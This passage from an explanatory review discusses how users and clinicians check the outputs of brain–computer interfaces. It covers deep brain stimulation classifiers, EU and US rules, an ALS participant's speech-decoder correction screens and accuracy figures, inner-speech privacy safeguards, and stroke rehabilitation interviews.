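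Time since surgery could mislead a network trained to detect recovery by separating early recordings from late ones. Patients usually feel worse at the start of treatment than months later, but the tissue around the electrode also changes over those months, so the network might learn to detect healing tissue instead. A faithful explanation would then describe a signal that rises steadily in everyone, including patients who don't improve. Researchers can check which one the network learned by looking at patients who relapse, because only a marker of recovery should reverse.

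*Intraoperative neural signals predict rapid antidepressant effects of deep brain stimulation* took a similar approach with eight patients. A classifier learned to distinguish recordings made before the first stimulation during surgery from those made after it. The researchers ranked three frequency bands by their importance to the classifier, then tested them as predictors of improvement. Depression scores fell by 45.6% after a week, and this improvement correlated with a decrease in a signal from the stimulated region.

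Comparing the signal with patients' symptoms gives stronger evidence than the ranking alone, which shows only what separated the two sets of recordings. But with only eight patients and several bands searched, one band may correlate with improvement by chance. The result would have to hold in a new group of patients before a clinician could rely on it.

### What EU and US rules require

Schopp and colleagues classify deep brain stimulators that use AI as high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 of the Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires human oversight, which includes enabling overseers to override an output and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

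Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in October 2021. The regulators recommend that developers give users clear information and consider how well people and the AI perform together, not just the model's accuracy. The principles do not create legal duties of their own.

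Schopp and colleagues argue that these European and American frameworks do not define what makes an explanation meaningful. They want regulators to set a minimum standard for each clinical use. For a decoder that advises clinicians, the standard should include how accurate clinicians are when the advice is wrong, both with and without the explanation. The ProtoPMed-EEG study could have reported their accuracy with the explanation in these cases, using the answers it had already collected.

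## How people who use a brain–computer interface can check its output

People who speak through a decoder know what they meant to say, so they would notice a wrong sentence at once, however fluent it was. A clinician who reads an EEG label doesn't know the right answer, so wrong advice can mislead even an experienced doctor.

Objecting to a wrong sentence in time is harder. Listeners may already have read or heard it, and someone who can't speak or type needs another way to stop it. The participant with ALS who uses the speech system at home can move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, so he usually objects by looking at buttons on a screen.

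### How the ALS participant confirms a sentence

Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, describe the screens he uses. A sentence goes through four steps:

1. The system detects that he is trying to speak and displays the decoded words as he goes.
2. He ends the sentence by selecting "Done" or by waiting six seconds. The decoder then processes the whole sentence again and produces the final text.
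3. He rates the text as "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect", or opens a correction screen first.
4. He can have the synthetic voice read the sentence aloud or send the text to his computer.

He presses a button by looking at it for 0.5 to 1 second, so confirming a sentence takes much less time than saying it. At his average rate of 56 words a minute, 11 words take about 12 seconds, and the final processing adds to that. With the newest decoder, Card and colleagues measured a median processing time of 1.2 seconds for sentences under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones.

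The user's rating helps people in the room judge how far to trust the sentence. The system also trains the decoder on sentences he has confirmed, so if he accepted a wrong one, the decoder could learn to connect his brain activity with words he did not mean. He told the researchers that he presses the wrong rating by accident for less than 1% of sentences.

The system speaks a sentence aloud only when the user commands it to, but it shows the words on the screen without a command. A visitor who can see the monitor may read a wrong sentence before the user can reject it.

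The participant in Card and colleagues' study sometimes turns off the rating step. In written answers published with the study, he estimates that he does this three or four times a week, when his chair is too far from the eye tracker or when he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences, but a mistake in an emergency could matter more than most.

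### Copying accuracy and daily ratings

The man used the home system for 3,801 hours. Once he and his care partners could start it without researchers, he used it on 364 of 397 days. His utterances averaged about 11 words.

If errors are independent, the best copying score of 99.2% gives an 11-word sentence this chance of containing none:

0.992¹¹ ≈ 91.5%

Decoding errors often cluster in the same sentence. The participant describes sentences in which the decoder goes off track and ruins everything. At 99.2% accuracy, 1,000 sentences of 11 words contain 88 wrong words. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 85 sentences. If they came four to a sentence, they would affect only 22, leaving 97.8% of sentences free of errors.

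The same calculation shows why the home ratings are much lower than the best copying score suggests. The table also uses the accuracy reported for the same man in an earlier paper, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*.

| Situation | Words correct | 11-word sentences without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, best decoder | 99.2% | 91.5% (calculated) |
| Copying, earlier decoder | 97.5% | 75.7% (calculated) |
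| Copying, silent speech | 96.5% | 67.6% (calculated) |
| Home use, all lengths | not measured | 53.3% (his own rating) |

In silent speech, he moves his face without using his voice. He came to prefer it at home because it took less effort, and it raised his speed in the copying task from 30.6 to 49.7 words a minute. The *Peer Review File* (2026) adds that he can accept the lower accuracy because the interface lets him correct mistakes. The correction screen has therefore affected how he speaks, as well as what he can do afterwards.

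Silent speech and the older decoder could explain much of the gap. Long utterances don't explain the rest, because the average of 11 words already includes them. Card and colleagues found that fatigue and topic affected accuracy, and they didn't fix a major software fault in the decoder's background calibration until day 412 after the operation. The participant thinks most of his completely wrong sentences come from repeated attempts to get one exact word. If he failed five times to get a difficult name and then succeeded, the log would contain five failures even though his listener got the right name.

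The two percentages measure different things. In the copying task, software counts every difference, but at home he has to judge from memory during a conversation. He might accept "thank you so much" when he had tried to say "thank you very much", despite the instruction to rate strictly. Card and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check his ratings independently.

The figure of 92% "at least mostly correct" also depends on his definition, which counts a sentence as mostly correct if at least about two thirds of its words are right. An 11-word sentence with three wrong words would pass, and if one of those errors were a missing "not", the sentence would mean the opposite of what he intended. He adds that most of the longer sentences in this group are 85% to 95% correct, well above the minimum.

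### Four ways to check a sentence

A user of the home system can read the sentence before the voice speaks it and look at alternatives. A system could also show how confident the decoder was or which words depend mainly on the language prior, but neither Card and colleagues nor Peracha and colleagues report testing either of these.

| Check | Error it can catch | Cost in time | Evidence from users |
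|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the voice speaks | Any error the user notices | Reading time and 0.5–1 second to press a button | One person, nearly two years at home |
| Choosing another sentence | An error for which the correct sentence is among the five best candidates | 18 seconds on average | Same person |
| Replacing single words | A wrong, missing or extra word | 46 seconds on average | Same person |
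| Confidence display | A word the decoder was unsure about | A glance, plus time spent on false alarms | Proposal |
| Marker for the language prior | A word the language model chose against the neural evidence | A glance, plus time spent on false alarms | Proposal |

The home study shows that one person could use the first three checks every day. It doesn't measure how many errors each check prevents, because it had no comparison period with the same decoder but without the check.

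#### Alternatives and the price of a correction

At first, the man had to repeat a whole sentence if one word was wrong. The team then gave him a screen with alternative sentences, later added alternatives for single words, and finally put both on one screen.

| Correction screen | Average time | Fully correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
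| Both on one screen, with more editing tools | 62 seconds | 59% |

Peracha and colleagues conclude that the user found the final version worth the extra time, which is plausible because he kept choosing to use it. But the rise to 59% can't be credited to the redesigned screen alone, because they introduced it on day 616, two weeks after a more accurate decoder, and sentences with fewer errors are easier to repair. His own estimate was only about 30% to 40%, which suggests that a user's memory is not reliable enough to replace a log.

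He changed single words in 91.2% of the sentences he repaired completely. These sentences averaged 18 words and would take him about 19 seconds to say. Adding 46 seconds for the correction lowers his speed from 56 to roughly 17 words a minute, which is still faster than the 6.3 words a minute he typed with a head-controlled mouse. The estimate is rough because the totals in Card and colleagues' paper imply about 10.5 words per corrected sentence on average, and neither paper explains the difference.

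Because each correction takes so long, he has to choose which errors to fix. He usually tries to fix a sentence with one mistake and skips one that is obviously beyond repair. A listener can often work out what a slightly wrong sentence means in conversation, but the same error in a written report might be worth a minute of his time to fix.

The two kinds of alternative have different sources. The alternative sentences are the ones the decoder ranked just below its output, so they show part of its computation. If all five contain "peas", the user learns that the search found no sentence with "bees" that scored high enough to be listed.

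The alternative words come from ModernBERT, a language model that suggests words to fit the rest of the sentence. For "please pass the peas", it might suggest "salt" or "butter", because people often ask for them at the table. The brain signal might have pointed to "bees", but Peracha and colleagues don't describe using the signal to make these suggestions. The list can help him repair the sentence, but it doesn't explain what the decoder nearly chose.

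When the user typed a replacement on an on-screen keyboard, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% when he used the other editing tools. He may have chosen the keyboard for different kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't prove that typing is better. Typing is the obvious choice for names and passwords, which a language model is unlikely to guess.

#### Confidence and the language prior

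A confidence display would direct the user's attention to doubtful words. Suppose a 100-word message contains five wrong words, and the display marks ten words, including four of the wrong ones. The user can find those four errors by checking only the marked words, but will miss the fifth if they trust the unmarked words.

The display would have to show something more useful than the decoder's total score. In the earlier example with full weight on the language model, "peas" scored −18 and "bees" −20. If these were the only candidates, the probability of "peas" would be

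e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 88%

The decoder would seem fairly confident, although the neural evidence favoured "bees". A marker for the language prior would expose this conflict.

This marker would also produce false alarms, because the language model is often correct when it overrides the neural evidence. If the model overrode the evidence for 20 words in a long message and was correct about 17 of them, the marker would highlight those 17 words along with the three errors. The speaker could dismiss the false alarms at a glance, but a listener, who doesn't know what the speaker meant, might start to doubt words that are correct.

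The speaker can already see that a word is wrong, so an explanation would probably help most by showing how to fix it. If the neural evidence for "bees" was weak, saying the word again might help. If the evidence was strong but the language model still favored another word, another attempt would probably fail in the same way, so it would be quicker to type the word or add context, such as "the bees in the jar". Since day 361, the home system's language model has also received the most recent sentences. Earlier talk about dinner could make "peas" more likely, and the user might need to change the context or spell the word.

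Researchers could test this with their existing participants by showing the marker for a random half of the sentences, then comparing how many errors remain and how long the repairs take. One person produces thousands of sentences, so even a single participant could provide useful evidence about whether the marker helps them.

#### When the user can hardly move

All these checks require some way to respond. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* points out that eye control often fails in late-stage ALS. The home system has a substitute cursor that the man moves by imagining hand movements. In a test, he selected large targets faster by gaze than with this neural cursor (2.59 versus 1.67 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy). He normally uses gaze for the speech interface and the neural cursor for his computer.

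The neural cursor uses the same implant as the speech decoder. If a cable came loose, the user could lose both his speech and his means of rejecting wrong words. An eye tracker or a switch is safer as a check because it can still work when the brain recording fails.

*RSVP Keyboard with inquiry preview* describes a different solution for people who retain a little voluntary movement. The system is a scalp EEG speller that presents letters in quick succession, and the new version lets users preview the letters and respond with a switch. It combines the switch signal with the EEG and a language model's predictions, so an accidental press won't necessarily determine the letter. Twenty-four people without disabilities and one person with incomplete locked-in syndrome tried it with mixed results, so a check that helps one user may slow another down.

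### Speech the person did not mean to share

Correction screens can't protect private thoughts, because a user can reject a sentence only after it has appeared. Researchers once had a reason to think decoders would rarely reveal such thoughts. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* argued that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's motor areas and only weakly activates the patterns for moving the mouth. If so, a decoder that relied on those patterns would respond mainly to deliberate attempts to speak.

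Later recordings from inside the cortex weakened this argument. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with implanted microelectrodes, including T12 and the ALS participant with the home system. They found that inner speech, the words people say only in their heads, produced a weaker version of the activity for attempted speech. Using recordings from one part of T12's motor cortex, a classifier identified which of seven words she was trying to say 97.9% of the time. It identified which word she was imagining 72.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

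Hearing words produced similar patterns. In a participant who had had a stroke, the classifier was right more often about words she heard (92.1%) than about words she tried to say aloud (80.0%).

Three participants also imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned the sentences into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rates for the two participants who tried it were 26% to 54%. These decoders were trained on inner speech, but decoders trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined sentences better than chance, which is more worrying for privacy.

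#### Thoughts nobody had asked for

Both tests used words that the researchers had chosen, so Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise during each count. The rising order is good evidence of counting, but the language model in this test could output only numbers, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary decoder would reveal the count.

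When the participants counted, the decoder with its normal large vocabulary produced an average of 0.45 number words for one participant and 2.0 for the other. When they imagined unrelated sentences, the averages were 0 and 0.09. The output therefore contained some of the counting, but far less than a full transcript of it.

The researchers also asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the text was gibberish, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. The immediate risk for users is probably that the decoder will output an occasional unintended word rather than a readable inner monologue.

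#### Training a decoder to stay silent

Average activity also differed between attempted and inner speech, regardless of the word. Kunz and colleagues call this difference the motor-intent dimension. If, hypothetically, activity along this dimension averaged 10 during attempted speech and 4 during inner speech, a decoder could treat values well below 7 as private. When the researchers removed this dimension from the recordings, a classifier still recognised the words about as well but was worse at telling attempted from inner speech.

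The researchers used the difference to train a safer decoder, labelling attempted sentences with the correct phonemes and imagined sentences with "silence". In tests on stored recordings, it stayed almost silent during inner speech and decoded attempted speech as accurately as before. They have yet to test it in real time. People also imagined the training sentences on request, and these may differ from unprompted thoughts.

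This solution doesn't suit people who want to communicate by inner speech because trying to speak tires them. For them, the researchers tested a lock that stops the decoder from producing text until it recognises a keyword the person says silently. In a real-time test with T12, the decoder correctly detected the keyword or ignored other speech 98.75% of the time. The published uncertainty range (93.23% to 99.97%) fits one error in 80 trials.

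That is a good result for a first test, but everyday use would need another measure. If a user imagined 1,000 phrases a day and the decoder mistook 1% of them for the keyword, it would unlock by accident ten times a day. Researchers should report false unlockings per day as well as accuracy per trial. They should also test the decoder while the user hears or reads the keyword, since both produce motor cortex activity similar to that of inner speech.

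The home system has simpler protections. The participant can switch off speech detection, which stops new speech from reaching the screen. He can also turn on privacy mode, which prevents the system from saving any data. The decoder still displays words in privacy mode, so the setting protects him from later analysis but not from someone looking at his monitor.

### Explanations for patients in stroke rehabilitation

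Some BCIs help people practise movement after a stroke. A patient imagines moving the weakened hand, a decoder detects the attempt from scalp EEG, and a motorised support moves the hand. The patient knows whether they tried, but not why an attempt failed. They may have lost concentration, an electrode may have had poor contact, or the decoder may have made a mistake.

In *From Dyad to Triad*, Rajpura and Meena (2026) asked three stroke survivors and three family caregivers in central India what information would help. Two of the survivors had aphasia, a language disorder that can make it hard to speak or understand others. Participants first tried a BCI, then watched seven two-minute videos about a patient called Sunita. In one, her system reports a weak signal and tells her to focus more, but doesn't explain how.

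The survivors wanted different things:

| Survivor | Amount of detail | Who should explain errors | Whom to believe if the doctor and the BCI score disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, mild attention deficit | A short report | The machine | The doctor |
| P2, moderate difficulty understanding language | A score for each task | The machine | The BCI |
| P3, severe difficulty producing language | Not reported | A family member | The doctor |

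These answers are a reason to let patients choose how much detail they see and who explains it. Rajpura and Meena acknowledge that the answers are weak evidence of what stroke survivors in general want. They present the interview method as their main contribution and did not test any explanations.

The method may also have influenced the answers. The staff used comparisons, such as a school report with a mark for each subject, and P2 then asked for a score for each task. They also asked participants to choose between two options, which can make a slight preference look firm. P1 asked twice for a small report, but one of the doctors leading the session summarised the group's wish as a full report. Another doctor suggested that participants would have trusted the machine more if he had not been in the room.

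The researchers report these problems and recommend that interviewers record minority views before summing up. They also left 15 to 30 seconds of silence after each question, which helped people with aphasia answer. An explanation screen that disappeared after five seconds would exclude some of these people.

All participants said they would work harder, whether they believed the doctor or the machine. Rajpura and Meena take this to suggest that disagreement between the two may not stop patients from practising, but it could also be what patients say in front of their doctors. More effort also would not fix a loose electrode. P2 asked the system to "tell me what mistake I'm making", but if the equipment was at fault, the system would have to tell him that he had made no mistake in order to give a faithful explanation. Wrongly blaming patients could needlessly tire and discourage them.

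*Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* (2023), a review, proposes that developers plan explanations by deciding what they need to explain, why, to whom and how. After a failed hand movement, for example, an engineer might need a map of the channels, while a caregiver needs to know which electrode to press back into place. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Brain-Computer Interface-driven Rehabilitation* (Rajpura, 2026) is a doctoral research plan for explanations that would help patients correct their own attempts and judge how much to trust the system.

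A simple experiment could test one of these proposals. Researchers could loosen an electrode in some practice sessions and leave the equipment intact in others. Half of the patients would see only "weak signal", and the other half would also see whether the electrode had good contact. If the explanation works, patients in the second group should ask for help with the electrode when it is loose and adjust their own attempts when it is not.
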